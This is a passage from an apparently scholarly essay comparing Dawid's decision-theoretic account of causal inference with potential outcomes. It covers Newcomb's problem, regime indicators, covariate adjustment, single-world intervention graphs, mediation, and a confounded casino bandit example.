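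In another of Hedden's examples, a person enjoys going for a walk and hopes for cake at dinner, but the walk has no effect on the menu. Hedden argues that causal decision theory ignores the value of the walk, because an act doesn't cause itself. Gallow answers that the outcomes already include the act. If the walk and the cake are each worth 2 and cake has a probability of one half, walking is worth ½ × 4 + ½ × 2 = 3 and staying at home is worth 1. Dawid can also include the value of the act by letting the loss L(y, x) depend on the act x as well as the response y.

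Gallow also shows that Stalnaker, Gibbard, Harper, Lewis, Sobel and Joyce all stated their theories with counterfactuals, and that Skyrms accepted a counterfactual version of his. The textual evidence is strong, and the dispute is largely about terminology. Most philosophical versions of causal decision theory use counterfactuals, but they apply them to one act at a time, so they give no reason to think that a person choosing a treatment needs the joint distribution of potential outcomes.

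### Is P_x a counterfactual under another name?

A critic could accept all this and still say that Dawid has only renamed counterfactuals. Dawid defines P_x as the person's uncertainty about what would happen "were I to perform" the action, which is the grammar of a counterfactual. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Counterfactuals* (2019) describes counterfactuals as "conditionals concerning hypothetical possibilities", so the condition need not be false. Pearl has used almost the same words as Dawid to explain the conditionals people use in decisions: "if I were to perform A, then I believe B would come about".

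The objection also has a mathematical version. Richardson and Robins (2023), in *Potential outcome and decision theoretic foundations for statistical causality*, reformulate Dawid's theory in a way they describe as essentially equivalent to his. The reformulated theory has the same structure as their own graphs, which use potential outcomes.

Dawid doesn't need counterfactual determinacy, because P_x is the probability of an outcome under a supposition, not the probability that a conditional is true. In the coin bet, P_1 gives heads a probability of 0.5 even if there is no fact about how the coin would land. This is a better defence than Dawid's own answer that the supposition is hypothetical and not counterfactual, which only concerns what to call it.

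The mathematical result is also compatible with this defence. Richardson and Robins call their diagrams single-world intervention graphs because each graph shows what would happen under one set of imposed treatments. Translating P_1 and P_0 into separate statements about Y(1) and Y(0) does not supply their joint distribution. The critic is right that Dawid reasons about what would happen if someone acted, but Dawid has still removed that joint distribution from the standard framework.

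### Newcomb's problem

The objection does expose a gap in Dawid's account. Kment (2023), in *Decision, Causality, and Pre-Determination*, notes that most decision theories can use the same formula, which weights the value of each outcome by its probability on the supposition that the person performs the act. The theories disagree about what kind of supposition this is. Dawid's rule has the same form, so it doesn't settle the disagreement.

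Newcomb's problem, which Robert Nozick published in 1969, shows why counterfactual conditionals matter in theories of rational choice. You can take only an opaque box, or take both it and a transparent box that contains $1,000. Yesterday a predictor put $1,000,000 in the opaque box if they predicted that you would take only that box, and otherwise left it empty. You are 99% sure the prediction was right, and nothing you do now can change what the boxes contain.

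*Evidential decision theory* treats the supposition as a piece of information, so the person uses the probability of each outcome given that they perform the act. Taking one box would be strong evidence that the money is there. Causal decision theory holds fixed whatever the act cannot influence. If p is your present probability that the opaque box contains the money, the expected winnings are:

| Supposition | Opaque box alone | Both boxes |
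|---|---|---|
| Evidential | $990,000 | $11,000 |
| Causal | $1,000,000 × p | $1,000,000 × p + $1,000 |

The evidential and causal readings each supply a distribution P_x for each action. Dawid's rule then selects taking one box on the evidential reading and taking both on the causal reading.

Fusco's example of therapy is closer to medicine. People who see a therapist are more likely than others to be anxious, so seeing a therapist is evidence of anxiety. But this is no reason to avoid therapy, since therapy doesn't make people anxious. Someone who compared P_1 and P_0 on the evidential reading might avoid it anyway.

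Dawid clearly intends the causal reading, because he describes an agent who sets the action from outside. But some of his explanations fit the evidential reading. He told Vovk and Shafer that his subject is "conditional or hypothetical prediction", as if these were the same thing. His assumption of temporal coherence also equates supposing an action with having taken it, provided the person learns nothing else.

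In Newcomb's problem the two can differ. Suppose p is 0.5. On the causal reading, you give the money a probability of 0.5 when you suppose taking one box. But after taking it, and before opening it, you would be 99% sure that the money is there. Fusco explains a general result, first proved by Gibbard and Harper, that accounts for the change. If A is true, "if A were true, S would be true" holds exactly when S does. Therefore

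P(A □→ S | A) = P(S and A) / P(A) = P(S | A).

Once you learn that you have acted, your probability for the counterfactual becomes the ordinary conditional probability that evidential decision theorists use. Fusco shows that the same thing happens in Lewis's version with chances.

Dawid could reply that you also learn what kind of person you are by taking one box, so temporal coherence does not apply because you have learned more than the act. This is reasonable, but P_x must then leave out whatever your choice reveals about you. You need some way to decide what to leave out, and in Newcomb's problem that means knowing what your choice can influence. Dawid treats external manipulation as an undefined starting point, easy to grasp intuitively but philosophically contentious, and gives no argument for the causal reading to someone who does not already accept it.

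Counterfactual theories have a similar difficulty. Suppose the predictor never errs and you take both boxes, leaving with $1,000. Gallow observes that many people can hear two claims about taking only one box as true. One is that you would have had the million, because the predictor would have foreseen your choice. The other is that you would have had nothing, because the box was already empty. Causal decision theorists have to choose the second reading to recommend taking both boxes. They justify it by saying that people should hold fixed what they can't influence, so the conditional form alone does not supply the causal content missing from P_x.

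Christopher Meek and Clark Glymour suggested defining causal supposition without a counterfactual. As *Hypothetical revision and matter-of-fact supposition* summarises it, supposing that A were true means supposing, as a matter of fact, that someone had acted to bring A about. This definition suits Dawid, whose notation X←x already distinguishes imposed treatments from others. It explains the difference in the therapy example, where being sent to therapy is weaker evidence of anxiety than going because you felt the need. It doesn't settle Newcomb's problem, because the predictor may also be good at predicting deliberate interventions.

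Fernandes (2016), in *A Deliberative Account of Causation*, tries to explain why the causal reading should matter to someone making a choice. She holds that A causes B if deciding on A for the sake of B, in proper deliberation, would be good evidence of B. For example, deciding to take an umbrella to stay dry is good evidence that you will stay dry. Following Huw Price, she argues that because deliberation comes before the decision, it undermines the evidence the decision would give about the past. If she is right, people who use the evidence they have as deliberators will reach the causal answer without a separate theory of counterfactuals. But Newcomb's problem stipulates that the predictor is reliable about people who deliberate, so someone who takes one box could deny that deliberation removes the evidence.

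Not everyone thinks the causal reading is always right. Kment discusses a bet devised by Arif Ahmed in which you are certain that the past and the laws of nature determine everything you do. The bet concerns Q, the proposition that the past and the laws guarantee you will keep your arm down.

| Action | Q is true | Q is false |
|---|---|---|
| Raise your arm | Win $10 | Lose $1 |
| Keep it down | Win $1 | Lose $10 |

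You can't influence Q, and raising your arm is $9 better whether Q is true or false, so on the usual causal reading you should raise it. But if you raise your arm, Q is false and you lose $1, while if you keep it down, Q is true and you win $1. Kment agrees with Ahmed that you should keep it down. He thinks you should use the evidential reading to the extent that you think facts beyond your influence determine your action, and the causal reading to the extent that you don't.

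## Learning from observational data without potential outcomes

The distributions P_1 and P_0 describe what happens when someone imposes a treatment. A randomised trial in which everybody complies provides data on this. Medical records usually don't, because doctors and patients choose treatments for reasons that may be connected with the outcome. Dawid's fourth premise, that data can inform P_1 and P_0, therefore needs a justification for using data on chosen treatments to learn about imposed ones.

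In an invented example, half of 1,000 patients have a severe form of a disease and half have a mild form. Their doctors give a drug to 80% of the severe cases and 20% of the mild ones.

| Patients | Treated | Recovered | Untreated | Recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Severe | 400 | 160 (40%) | 100 | 20 (20%) |
| Mild | 100 | 80 (80%) | 400 | 280 (70%) |
| All | 500 | 240 (48%) | 500 | 300 (60%) |

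Treated patients did better than untreated ones in both groups. Overall, though, 48% of treated patients recovered, compared with 60% of untreated ones, so someone who saw only the bottom row would refuse the drug. Treated patients did worse overall because most of them were severe cases. Statisticians call this kind of reversal Simpson's paradox.

### Distributions that carry over

Dawid deals with the problem by introducing a *regime indicator* F for the circumstances in which data arise. F is 1 if someone imposes the treatment, 0 if someone withholds it, and "idle" if nobody intervenes. Like the choice in the decision tree, F has no probability distribution. The treatment a patient receives, X, is always 1 when F = 1 and always 0 when F = 0, but it varies from patient to patient when F is idle. Imposing the treatment, X←1, means setting F = 1, and P_1 is the distribution of Y in that regime.

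Records come from the idle regime, but the doctor has to choose between F = 1 and F = 0. Nothing in logic connects the three regimes, so the researcher has to assume that some part of the distribution is the same in all of them. The simplest assumption is

Y ⊥ F | X.

"Y is independent of F given X" means that once we know which treatment a patient received, our prediction of the outcome is the same whether somebody imposed the treatment or it came about by itself.

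For ordinary random variables, A ⊥ B | C means that the distribution of A, given both B and C, depends only on C. Dawid calls his version *extended conditional independence*, because F is not random. For each treatment x, the assumption requires one distribution of Y to serve in every regime where X = x can occur. X = 1 never occurs when F = 0, so the assumption amounts to two equations:

P(Y = y | X = 1, F = idle) = P_1(y)

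P(Y = y | X = 0, F = idle) = P_0(y).

A researcher can estimate the left-hand sides from records, but the doctor needs the right-hand sides. The assumption is that the two distributions are the same under intervention as in the idle regime. If it held in the example, the doctor could use the 48% and 60% from the records and would be right to withhold the drug.

The order of the symbols matters. The distribution of Y may or may not change with F, but F has no distribution, so "F ⊥ Y" has no direct meaning. With care, researchers can otherwise use the same algebra for these statements as for ordinary independence.

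F can also represent a setting instead of an intervention. In Dawid's example, a clinical test has the same false positive and false negative rates wherever doctors use it. If X is whether the patient has the condition, Y is the test result and F is the hospital, then Y ⊥ F | X again, and error rates estimated in one hospital apply in others.

### Treating others as similar to oneself

Suppose a person with a headache has data from a large group of people who took aspirin. Dawid uses de Finetti's idea of *exchangeability* to explain when that person may use the group's results as P_1.

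The person first has to regard the group's outcomes as exchangeable, which means that the probability they give any list of outcomes stays the same if the names beside the outcomes are shuffled. De Finetti's theorem then lets them treat the outcomes as independent draws from one unknown distribution, which they can learn from a large group. Strictly, the theorem assumes that the group could grow without limit. The person also has to judge that, if they took aspirin, their own outcome would be exchangeable with the group's. The distribution learned from the group is then P_1. Two parallel judgements about people who took nothing give P_0, which completes the decision tree.

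These judgements depend on what the person knows. Suppose that evening headaches last longer than morning ones. Someone who knows which members of the group had evening headaches can't treat the members as interchangeable. Someone who knows only that the group contains both kinds can, because they have the same information about every member. Even if the members are interchangeable, the person's own headache may not be comparable to theirs. If today's headache is unusually severe, the person should look for records of severe headaches or build a model that allows for severity.

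Dawid distinguishes between whether a study compares similar groups and whether its results apply to people outside it. A trial that enrols only men aged 25 to 49 with mild headaches may compare similar groups but provide little evidence about a 20-year-old woman with a severe headache, because the men are exchangeable with each other but not with her. He admits that arguments for extending results to someone outside the study are usually somewhat speculative and hard to support with data.

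So far, the aspirin group and the untreated group have been taken as given. In practice, both usually come from a single collection of people, and the way people end up in one group or the other can bias the comparison. Before anyone takes anything, the person deciding whether to take aspirin may regard everyone in the collection as similar, meaning that their outcomes would be exchangeable if all of them took aspirin, and also if none did. (This also requires a version of the no-interference assumption that concerns only distributions.) But suppose that people with evening headaches take aspirin more often. Then taking aspirin is evidence of an evening headache, so the takers and the others are no longer alike, and the person can't be similar to both groups.

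### Wanting a treatment and getting it

To describe this difficulty, Dawid introduces a second treatment variable, the *intention to treat*, X*, which is the treatment a patient would receive if nobody intervened, whether the patient or the doctor chooses it. In the idle regime, X = X*. Under F = 1 or F = 0, the patient gets the imposed treatment, whatever X* is.

A researcher can then ask about a patient who was going to get the drug but is prevented from taking it (X* = 1, F = 0). This is hypothetical, not counterfactual, because it concerns a moment before any treatment. X* exists before anyone intervenes, so its distribution is the same in all three regimes (X* ⊥ F).

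The link between records and interventions is an assumption Dawid calls *distributional consistency*. Learning that a patient in the idle regime received the drug tells us that the patient was going to get it and that the patient did get it. The distribution of the outcome should therefore be the same as for a patient who was going to get the drug and on whom someone then imposed it:

P(Y = y | X = x, F = idle) = P(Y = y | X* = x, F = x).

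The usual consistency assumption concerns each person's outcome, while Dawid's concerns only the distribution of outcomes. Under his version, if somebody imposed the drug on the 500 patients who were going to get it anyway, 48% should still recover, though not necessarily the same 240 people.

*Ignorability* is the condition that X* carries no information about the outcome once someone has imposed a treatment, Y ⊥ X* | F = x. Combined with distributional consistency, it justifies using the records directly:

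P(Y = y | X = 1, F = idle) = P(Y = y | X* = 1, F = 1) = P(Y = y | F = 1) = P_1(y).

The first step uses distributional consistency, the second uses ignorability, and the third uses the definition of P_1. The same steps apply to P_0, so Y ⊥ F | X.

Suppose that in the example severity is the only thing that connects the doctors' choices with recovery. The recovery rates for each combination of X* and F are then:

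| Regime | Patients who were going to get the drug | Patients who were not | Everyone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drug imposed (F = 1) | 48% | 72% | 60% |
| Drug withheld (F = 0) | 30% | 60% | 45% |

The records contain only the 48% and the 60% in the middle columns. Ignorability fails because the patients the doctors passed over would do much better on the drug than the patients they chose (72% against 48%). The first column also shows the effect of treatment on the treated. The drug raises recovery by 18 percentage points among patients who were going to get it, compared with 12 among the others.

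Records alone can't test ignorability. Every recorded patient who got the drug has X* = 1, so the records never show the 72% recovery rate on the drug for patients with X* = 0. Dawid considers randomisation the most convincing reason to believe in ignorability and warns against assuming it without a good argument. But a trial can test ignorability, whereas no trial can test an assumed value of the correlation ρ between Y(1) and Y(0). A trial that imposed the drug on everyone would find 60% recovery, which would show that the 48% from the records does not carry over to imposed treatment.

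### Adjusting for severity

The doctors' choices may be unrelated to the outcome among patients of equal severity. Let L be a variable that exists before treatment, such as severity. Dawid calls L a *sufficient covariate* if its distribution, jointly with that of X*, is the same whichever treatment someone imposes, and if ignorability holds among patients with the same value of L. With distributional consistency, these conditions imply

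L ⊥ F and Y ⊥ F | (L, X).

The mix of severe and mild patients carries over between regimes, and so does the recovery rate for each combination of severity and treatment. The adjustment formula follows in three steps:

P_x(y) = Σ_l P(y | L = l, F = x) P(L = l | F = x)

= Σ_l P(y | L = l, X = x, F = x) P(L = l | F = x)

= Σ_l P(y | L = l, X = x, F = idle) P(L = l | F = idle).

The first line divides the patients by severity. The second also conditions on X = x, which is certain when F = x. The third uses the two independence conditions to replace the interventional regime with the idle one, so all its terms are available from the records. The formula requires some treated and some untreated patients at every level of L, because otherwise the records would lack a rate for one of the groups.

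In the example,

P_1(recovery) = 0.5 × 0.4 + 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.60

P_0(recovery) = 0.5 × 0.2 + 0.5 × 0.7 = 0.45.

The doctor should treat. The raw 48% weights severe patients at 80%, their share of the treated, while the adjusted figure weights them at 50%, their share of all patients. A doctor who can see how severe the next patient's illness is doesn't need to average. That doctor can compare 40% with 20% if the illness is severe, or 80% with 70% if it is not, and should treat in both cases.

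L has to come before treatment. If the researcher adjusted for whether the patient's fever had fallen two days later, L ⊥ F would fail, because the drug may bring the fever down. If the doctors were also more likely to give the drug to frail patients, and frailty slows recovery, adjusting for severity alone would give the wrong answer. Dawid's notation makes clear which assumptions the researcher has to defend, but defending them requires knowledge of how the doctors chose treatments.

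Benedikt Höltgen and Robert Williamson have proposed an alternative that also avoids potential outcomes but relies on predictions for finite populations. Dawid treats exchangeable people as draws from an unknown distribution, which can only be estimated from a finite group. Höltgen and Williamson instead have the researcher predict the average outcome for a particular set of people under each treatment. In the example, the researcher might predict that if all of the next 200 patients get the drug, and half of them are severe, about 120 will recover. The hospital can treat them and count the recoveries. If only 90 recover, the researcher can look for the reason, perhaps by checking whether 40% of the severe patients recovered as predicted. The test needs no unobserved outcomes, because the predictions with and without the drug each concern a group that gets only one treatment. This approach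 does without the unknown distribution, but the researcher still needs a reason to expect the next 200 patients to resemble the earlier ones.

### Robins and Greenland's objection

In 2000, Dawid worked mainly with simple experiments, and Robins and Greenland objected in their comment that he had reached his conclusion by concentrating on randomised trials with complete compliance. They argued that nobody can avoid "counterfactuals or their logical equivalents" in observational studies, or in trials where some participants don't take their assigned treatment. Because many statisticians had long regarded causal inference from such data as illegitimate, Robins and Greenland thought it a serious oversight to dismiss counterfactuals without examining the cases where they had been most useful.

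This was a fair criticism of the 2000 paper, and the adjustment formula answers only part of it, since researchers often haven't recorded everything that influences the choice of treatment. Dawid later dealt with non-compliance as well. Let Z be the offer of treatment, which researchers make at random, X the treatment the patient takes, and U everything unrecorded that affects both taking the treatment and recovering. He assumes four things:

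- Z and U have the same joint distribution whether or not somebody intervenes on X: (Z, U) ⊥ F.
- The offer is unrelated to the unrecorded characteristics: U ⊥ Z | F.
- The offer affects recovery only by changing what the patient takes: Y ⊥ Z | (X, U, F).
- The distribution of recovery, given the treatment and U, carries over between regimes: Y ⊥ F | (X, U).

The earlier invented trial, in which 80% of patients took the treatment when offered it and 30% took it otherwise, shows what follows. Suppose that 40% of the patients with an offer took the treatment and recovered, 40% took it and did not recover, and 20% declined. If someone imposed the treatment on all of them, the first two groups' results should have the same distribution as before, by distributional consistency. The records don't show how the 20% who declined would do on the treatment, so their recovery rate r could be anything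 from 0 to 1:

P_1(recovery) = 0.40 + 0.20r, which lies between 0.40 and 0.60.

Suppose also that, among patients not offered the treatment, 20% went without it and recovered, while 30% got it elsewhere. By the same reasoning, P_0(recovery) lies between 0.20 and 0.50. The average effect is therefore between −0.10 and 0.40. The calculation doesn't classify anyone as a complier or use the pair Y(1), Y(0).

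Sequences of treatments are harder still. A doctor gives an initial treatment, then chooses a second based on the patient's response. Robins solved this problem in 1986 using potential outcomes, and his solution is called the g-formula. Dawid derives a simple case of it using one regime indicator for each treatment. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that 60% of patients improve on the initial treatment. With the second drug, 90% of those who improved recover, as do 50% of those who did not. If both conditional distributions carry over from the observational data to a setting where both treatments are imposed, and the initial treatment affects recovery only through the response, then giving everyone both treatments yields a recovery rate of 0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.74.

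Pearl says Dawid's approach can handle the analysis of non-compliance, although researchers first solved that problem with structural models. So Robins and Greenland were wrong if they meant that observational studies require the pair Y(1), Y(0). Their claim is harder to dismiss with its qualifier, "or their logical equivalents". Robins returned to this question more than twenty years later.

### One world at a time

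Richardson and Robins introduced *single-world intervention graphs* in 2013 to connect potential outcomes with causal graphs. A causal graph for the example has arrows from severity L to treatment X, from L to recovery Y, and from X to Y. To show an intervention, they split the treatment node in two. One half is the treatment the patient would naturally receive, and it keeps the arrow from L. The other half is the imposed value x, and it keeps the arrow to the outcome, which becomes Y(x).

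After the split, the natural treatment X and the outcome Y(x) are connected only through L, so Y(x) ⊥ X | L. This is ignorability among patients of equal severity.

The standard formulation of ignorability requires the pair (Y(1), Y(0)) to be independent of X. This is stronger than the condition in the graphs, which requires only that Y(1) and Y(0) each be independent of X. The average treatment effect needs only the weaker condition, which corresponds exactly to Dawid's Y ⊥ X* | F. The stronger condition has no counterpart in his theory because the theory does not include the pair.

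To make Dawid's theory equivalent to their own, Richardson and Robins changed which treatment variables it keeps. In Dawid's version, X*, F and the received treatment X all appear in the assumptions, although F and X* together determine X. Dawid removes X* once it has done its work of justifying ignorability. Richardson and Robins keep X* and remove X instead. The reformulated theory then matches theirs item by item:

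| Single-world graphs | Dawid's theory with X* kept |
|---|---|
| Natural treatment X | Intention to treat X* |
| Imposed value x | F = x |
| Distribution of Y(x) | Distribution of Y when F = x |
| Y(x) ⊥ X | Y ⊥ X* given F = x |
| Joint distribution of Y(1) and Y(0) | None |

They argue that their version also needs fewer assumptions. Besides distributional consistency, it needs one independence condition for each variable, while Dawid's needs one for each variable and two more for each treatment. They regard distributional consistency as nearly a tautology, since an ideal intervention that gives patients the treatment they would have taken anyway should change nothing. Dawid considers it a real assumption, though not a demanding one.

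In *Potential outcomes and decision-theoretic foundations for statistical causality*, Dawid (2024) welcomed the correspondence but drew the opposite conclusion. He argued that if the two theories are essentially the same, and his contains no potential outcomes, then nobody needs potential outcomes to predict the effects of interventions. Nobody modelling coin tosses with an unknown probability of heads θ invents a separate toss Y(θ) for every possible value of θ and gives all of them a joint distribution, only to use them one at a time. Dawid compared the usual use of potential outcomes to doing this.

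Richardson and Robins argue for going further than this. If X* is settled before anyone decides whether to intervene, they say, then it is the same X* in every regime, and they see little reason why the outcomes under different regimes shouldn't also belong to one joint distribution. But X* precedes the intervention and the outcome Y follows it. A patient can have a single X* whatever the doctor does next, without it already being settled whether they would recover or relapse under each treatment. Dawid replies that even assuming X* is the same across regimes adds nothing to the analysis.

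The theories differ over whether X* is needed to recognise a causal relationship. Richardson and Robins imagine a manufacturer of food supplements whose customers have lower cholesterol than other people. The manufacturer hires a company to run a randomised trial and hints that future business depends on confirming this finding. The company leaves the trial unblinded and alters the measuring software until the results agree with the observational study. The distributions in the two regimes now match, so Y ⊥ F | X holds, but because of the tampering. If the theory includes X*, the fraud conflicts with a further condition, because people who would have chosen the supplement differ from those who wouldn't.

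Dawid answers that F stands for particular interventions, which the researcher has to describe. If F = 1 means "take the supplement and have a rigged machine measure your cholesterol", the data predict the result correctly, even if hardly anybody would want it. If F = 1 means only "take the supplement", the trial did not impose F = 1. He also points to a clinical test that works equally well in every hospital, where Y ⊥ F | X is useful and there is no intention to treat. He is right about what F means, but X* still has a practical advantage. A researcher who has to defend the claim that people who want a treatment are like people who don't will examine how people came to want it, and may notice that the trial agrees with the survey for a suspicious reason.

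Dawid warned against inferring Y ⊥ (F, X*) | X from the two statements Y ⊥ F | (X, X*) and Y ⊥ X* | (X, F). If F and X* always varied together, each would add no information about Y once we knew the other, even if both revealed a lot about Y. Richardson and Robins found the same fallacy in his own argument for the case of several treatments. Dawid acknowledged the error, repaired the argument with an extra assumption, and corrected several of their proofs. The equivalence still held after these corrections.

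### Where the causal knowledge comes from

Pearl had used an intervention variable like F in 1993 and soon dropped it. He explained in 2022 that F is redundant, because researchers need to know the causal graph before they can say what F does. What F does to Y depends on which way the influence between X and Y runs:

- If X influences Y and nothing else connects them, then Y ⊥ F | X. The distribution of Y for each value of X carries over.
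- If Y influences X, then Y ⊥ F. Imposing a value of X does nothing to Y.

For instance, holding a thermometer in hot water changes the reading X but not the patient's temperature Y. Choosing between the two conditions requires already knowing whether X influences Y or Y influences X.

Dawid agrees with the example but denies that it counts against him. He starts with a graph that includes F, and so already contains the causal assumptions, rather than adding F to a plain graph of the records afterwards. In his view, Pearl's graphs also include F, but implicitly, since their arrows are supposed to mean that each variable depends on its direct influences in the same way in every regime. Writing F down lets readers examine these assumptions. It also lets a researcher attach F only to the variables that somebody could intervene on.

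Pearl's remaining complaint is that Dawid's notation does not match how he thinks people picture causal knowledge. He says that after 37 years of working with it, he can look at a list of independence conditions and still not know whether he has left something out, which never happens to him with a graph. He may well be right about people, and Dawid himself calls graphs easier to understand than the bare algebra. But being easier to remember assumptions with doesn't determine which assumptions are needed. In the thermometer case, the picture and the condition Y ⊥ F lead to the same prediction.

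Shpitser asked why Dawid's approach uses graphs, since nothing in it seems to require them. Dawid replied that it doesn't need them. The approach rests on identifying the distributions that stay the same across regimes, and researchers can do all the reasoning with algebra. Sometimes no graph represents the assumptions.

Shpitser also showed that limiting F to genuine interventions costs less than one might expect. Suppose that a drug affects recovery only by lowering blood pressure M, and that some unrecorded characteristic influences both who takes the drug and who recovers, but has no direct influence on blood pressure. Researchers can then use the *front-door formula*:

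P_x(y) = Σ_m P(m | x) Σ_x′ P(y | x′, m) P(x′).

All the probabilities on the right come from the records. The first factor describes how the drug changes blood pressure. The inner sum describes how recovery depends on blood pressure, adjusted for the drug because people who take it differ from people who don't. The usual proof assumes an intervention that sets blood pressure to a chosen value, though no doctor can do this without using some drug. Shpitser proved the formula with an intervention on the drug alone. His proof uses X* but not the unrecorded characteristic, while Dawid's does the reverse.

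### Quantities that need two worlds

Pearl places questions about interventions on the second rung of a ladder of causal questions, and counterfactual questions on the third. He accepts Dawid's approach for the second rung but objects that it cannot answer third-rung questions, including many in *mediation analysis*, which studies how much of an effect passes through an intermediate variable. Dawid agrees that potential outcomes seem unavoidable on the third rung.

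Dawid's approach and the potential outcomes approach begin to differ in the analysis of mediation. Suppose a drug can help patients both by lowering their blood pressure and directly. Let X = 1 if a patient takes the drug and M = 1 if their blood pressure falls. One way to isolate the direct effect is to hold M at a fixed value m and compare the drug with no drug. This *controlled direct effect* concerns interventions on X and M, and Dawid can write it with two regime indicators.

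The *natural direct effect* gives each patient the drug while keeping M at the value it would have had in that same patient without the drug. It is

E[Y(1, M(0))] − E[Y(0, M(0))],

where M(0) is the patient's blood-pressure response without the drug, and Y(1, m) is the outcome with the drug and M = m. The first term combines an outcome from a world in which the patient takes the drug with a blood-pressure response from a world in which the patient doesn't. No regime produces this combination, because nobody can observe M(0) in a patient, go back, and then give the drug. A *cross-world* quantity is one that depends on several incompatible treatments of the same person in this way.

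A made-up example shows that experiments can't determine it, even if researchers can impose both the drug and a blood-pressure response. In the example, blood pressure falls without the drug in 30% of patients.

| Imposed treatment and blood-pressure response | Recovery |
|---|---|
| Drug, blood pressure falls | 70% |
| Drug, blood pressure does not fall | 40% |
| No drug, blood pressure falls | 50% |
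| No drug, blood pressure does not fall | 20% |

Suppose that nothing else connects blood pressure with recovery, so these rates are the same whether M arises by itself or someone imposes it. Without the drug, recovery is 0.3 × 0.5 + 0.7 × 0.2 = 0.29. If M(0) is also independent of Y(1, m), then

E[Y(1, M(0))] = 0.3 × 0.7 + 0.7 × 0.4 = 0.49,

and the natural direct effect is 0.20. But the independence of M(0) and Y(1, m) is itself a cross-world assumption. The patients whose blood pressure falls by itself may be the ones who do well on the drug, or the ones who do badly. If we drop the assumption, E[Y(1, M(0))] can lie anywhere between 0.10 and 0.70, so the direct effect can lie anywhere between −0.19 and 0.41. Every experiment that imposes the drug, the blood-pressure response or both would have the same results throughout this range.

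Pearl's structural models usually supply the missing assumption by making the unobserved influences on different variables independent. Richardson and Robins use potential outcomes themselves, but they reject this independence assumption and leave it out of their graphs. They object that it can't be tested, that it adds an enormous number of conditions most purposes don't require, and that it lets researchers calculate quantities no randomised experiment on the same variables could determine. On this question they are closer to Dawid than to Pearl, so the important disagreement is not between people who write Y(x) and people who write F = x.

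A doctor choosing between the drug and no drug needs 0.29 and the recovery rate with the drug, neither of which depends on the cross-world assumption. A version of the drug that doesn't affect blood pressure would be another treatment with its own P_x, which a trial could estimate. A company deciding whether to develop that version could at most use the natural direct effect to guess the trial's result beforehand. The guess would be only as good as the assumption that the new drug leaves each patient's blood pressure as it would have been without treatment and keeps the old drug's other effects.

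## Decisions that use what the agent was inclined to do

A doctor choosing between the drug and no drug has no use for the natural direct effect. Pearl and his colleagues have a stronger example, in which a counterfactual quantity does improve a choice. The quantity is the expected outcome under treatment x for someone who was about to choose a different treatment, x′:

E[Y(x) | X = x′].

Read literally, X = x′ means the person took x′, so the outcome Y(x) never happened. Yet someone who knows this quantity can sometimes make better decisions than someone who knows only the results of a randomised trial.

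### The effect of treatment on the treated

Statisticians have long used a quantity of this kind, the *effect of treatment on the treated*:

ETT = E[Y(1) | X = 1] − E[Y(0) | X = 1].

The effect of treatment on the treated is the average effect among people who get the treatment in the ordinary course of events. It equals their average outcome with treatment minus the average outcome they would have had without it. Under consistency, the first average can be taken from records, but the second is never recorded.

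In the earlier example of severe and mild cases, this effect was 18 percentage points, compared with 15 for all patients. A hospital thinking of withdrawing the drug needs the 18-point figure, because withdrawal makes no difference to patients who weren't going to get it.

Dawid defines the same quantity without potential outcomes. He takes a sufficient covariate, such as severity, works out the drug's average effect at each level, and averages over the mix of levels among the treated. The drug adds 20 points for severe cases and 10 for mild ones, and 80% of treated patients are severe, so the answer is 0.8 × 20 + 0.2 × 10 = 18. He and Sara Geneletti proved that every sufficient covariate gives the same answer, because it always equals

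ETT = [E(Y | F = idle) − E(Y | F = 0)] / Pr(X = 1 | F = idle).

Withholding the drug from everyone lowers recovery from 54% to 45%. The 9-point drop comes entirely from the half of patients who were getting the drug, so their recovery rate falls by 18 points. The formula requires records and a group from whom the drug was withheld, but no data on severity.

### A casino that exploits its customers' habits

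In *Bandits with Unobserved Confounders*, Bareinboim, Forney and Pearl (2015) turned this quantity into a decision rule for a *bandit problem*, in which a player repeatedly chooses between options with unknown payouts and learns from the results.

In their example, a casino has two new slot machines. The casino has discovered that customers' choices depend on whether they are drunk and whether the lights are blinking, though the customers don't know this. Sensors detect drunkenness, and the machines adjust their payouts accordingly. The four combinations of drunk or sober and blinking or not blinking are equally common.

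| Gambler | Lights | Machine 1 pays | Machine 2 pays | Gambler's natural choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sober | Off | 10% | 50% | Machine 1 |
| Sober | Blinking | 50% | 10% | Machine 2 |
| Drunk | Off | 40% | 20% | Machine 2 |
| Drunk | Blinking | 20% | 40% | Machine 1 |

Gamblers who choose their own machine win 15% of the time on either one. The law requires a payout rate of at least 30%, so state inspectors recruit gamblers and assign them to machines at random. In this test, each machine pays out exactly 30% of the time, and the casino passes.

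The two sets of results give a player no reason to prefer either machine. But a player about to play machine 1 must be in the first or last row of the table, where machine 2 wins 50% or 40% of the time. Switching therefore wins 45% of the time, and the same is true for a player about to play machine 2. Bareinboim and colleagues propose that players notice which machine x they are about to play, then play the machine a with the largest E[Y(a) | X = x].

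Regret is the expected winnings a player loses by not always choosing the better machine. Thompson sampling is a standard method that tends to pick whichever option the results so far favour. In simulations of 1,000 plays, repeated 1,000 times, it had an average regret of 150, in effect winning 30% of the time instead of 45%. A version that kept separate tallies for each inclination had a regret of 11. A third version, which also started with the records of what ordinary gamblers win, had a regret of 0.9.

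In a second casino, observational and randomised data favour different machines. Gamblers who choose machine 1 win 40% of the time and those who choose machine 2 win 15%, whereas under random assignment machine 2 is slightly better (37.5% against 35%). A player relying on randomised data can do no better than always play machine 2, but a player who always plays the machine they were not inclined to choose wins 45% of the time.

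### Inclination as something known beforehand

The casino example shows that a randomised trial does not always give a person all the information they need. Dawid's approach allows for this, because his P_x depends on everything the person knows before acting, and the gambler knows which machine they were about to play.

On his reading, the inclination is the intention to treat, X*. The quantity that Bareinboim and colleagues use is then an ordinary hypothetical expectation:

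E[Y(x) | X = x′] = E[Y | X* = x′, X←x].

The right-hand side concerns people who were inclined towards x′ but have x imposed on them. It contradicts no known fact, because the gambler has not yet played. *Personalised Decision-Making without Counterfactuals*, by Dawid and Senn, treats X* like any other characteristic a doctor might record, such as the marker in the blood test, so the gambler needs only a separate decision tree for each inclination.

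Bareinboim and colleagues came close to accepting this reading when they answered the reviewers of their paper. One reviewer wrote, in the reviews published by NIPS, the conference where the paper appeared, that if players can observe their intention beforehand, the problem is "just" a contextual bandit, in which the player sees some relevant information before each choice. Bareinboim and colleagues agreed that standard methods for contextual bandits can handle the problem by treating intent as the context. Another reviewer thought that X = 1 should mean that the gambler had actually played machine 1. Bareinboim and colleagues replied that in decision making it stands for the player's intent.

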